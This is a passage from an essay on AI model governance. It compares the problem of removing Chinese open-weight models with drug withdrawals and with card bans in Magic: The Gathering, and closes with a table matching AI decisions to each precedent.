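In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with American ones. The report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The three used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

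The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Accounts differ on how long it would take to remove the AI models. Smalley reports the warning that removal would take several years and billions of dollars. In their foreword, the chairmen apply those figures to earlier technology such as Huawei's, and write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Both accounts could be right, because one company that knows where it uses a model might replace it in months, but a whole country would first have to find every copy.

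Finding the copies may be the harder job. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, where an inspector would have more trouble finding it than a radio on a tower. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. Players at a large Magic tournament hand in a list of their cards, so Wizards knows how many people a ban would affect. Companies could keep similar lists of the models in their products, and the chairmen group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

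The chairmen also worry about dependence on the Chinese developers. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This mainly threatens access to future versions, since a company could keep running the copy it already has. The chairmen want to build an American alternative, so they have a reason to stress the dangers of delay. But their main point fits the experience of games, where a late ban takes a card from more people than an early one.

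### What drug withdrawals add

Medicine is a closer precedent than games for severe harm. Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, patients come to depend on drugs, and someone has to decide whether a few alarming reports justify withdrawing a drug from everyone. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) traced drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Deaths were associated with 114 of the withdrawals.

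For 330 drugs, or 71 percent, the best evidence available before the first withdrawal was no stronger than case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. Only 33 withdrawals, or 7 percent, had support from a randomised trial or a systematic review of studies. Reliance on case reports fell from 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64 percent for those launched in the 1990s. It was 35 percent for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that is only 9 drugs out of 26.

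Even with this low standard of proof, withdrawals were slow. The median delay between the first published report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Reports of harm tended to appear sooner for newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to quicker decisions. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators struggled to establish whether the drug had caused the harm. An AI developer could have the same trouble establishing whether its model caused a harm. Better monitoring will not help much if nobody has decided what the developer must do about a worrying report.

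These delays don't show how often regulators waited too long. The study includes only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out those that looked dangerous at first and turned out to be safe. Some of the early reports may also have been too weak to act on. A drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, which makes delays for recent drugs look shorter than they may prove to be.

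Withdrawals also varied greatly by country. Of the 462 drugs, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. African countries withdrew significantly fewer drugs than countries on other continents, and few of them had well-developed systems for monitoring side effects. A later survey, *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, found that national lists of the most important drugs still included some that had been withdrawn elsewhere. Similarly, a capability that one AI developer restricts could remain available from others, and users can switch chatbots much more easily than patients can switch countries.

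Onakpoya and colleagues recommend starting formal studies sooner and considering temporary suspensions or restrictions in the meantime. The cost rule supports the same policy for AI. Medicine also has experience with people who want the harmful effect, since abuse or dependence was a reason for 52 of the withdrawals.

A drug's chemistry stays the same for decades, while developers update AI models every few months. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of harm was four years, whereas OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. Magic players also study a new deck and deliberately change tactics, as chatbot users do with a new filter, but patients' bodies don't respond to a drug this way.

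| Decision about an AI model | Better guide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to wait for people to adapt | Games | Players change their behaviour in response to the system and to one another |
| How much weight to give a few reports of severe harm | Medicine | Regulators often act before a large study exists |
| How far to adjust a common, mild fault | Games | Publishers make many small changes and can measure each result |
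| What to do while investigating a severe harm | Medicine | A temporary suspension protects patients without settling the question |
| When to announce a change that people must plan around | Games | Wizards has tried several calendars and explained why each failed |
| Whether to publish weights | Neither | Wizards can ban a printed card from tournaments, and regulators can stop sales of a drug |

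Neither field offers much guidance on protecting people who never used the system. Players choose to play, and most patients harmed by a drug hoped to benefit from it. Pollution control is probably a better model for protecting the teacher or the woman in the photo, because it limits what a factory may do to neighbours who buy nothing from it.
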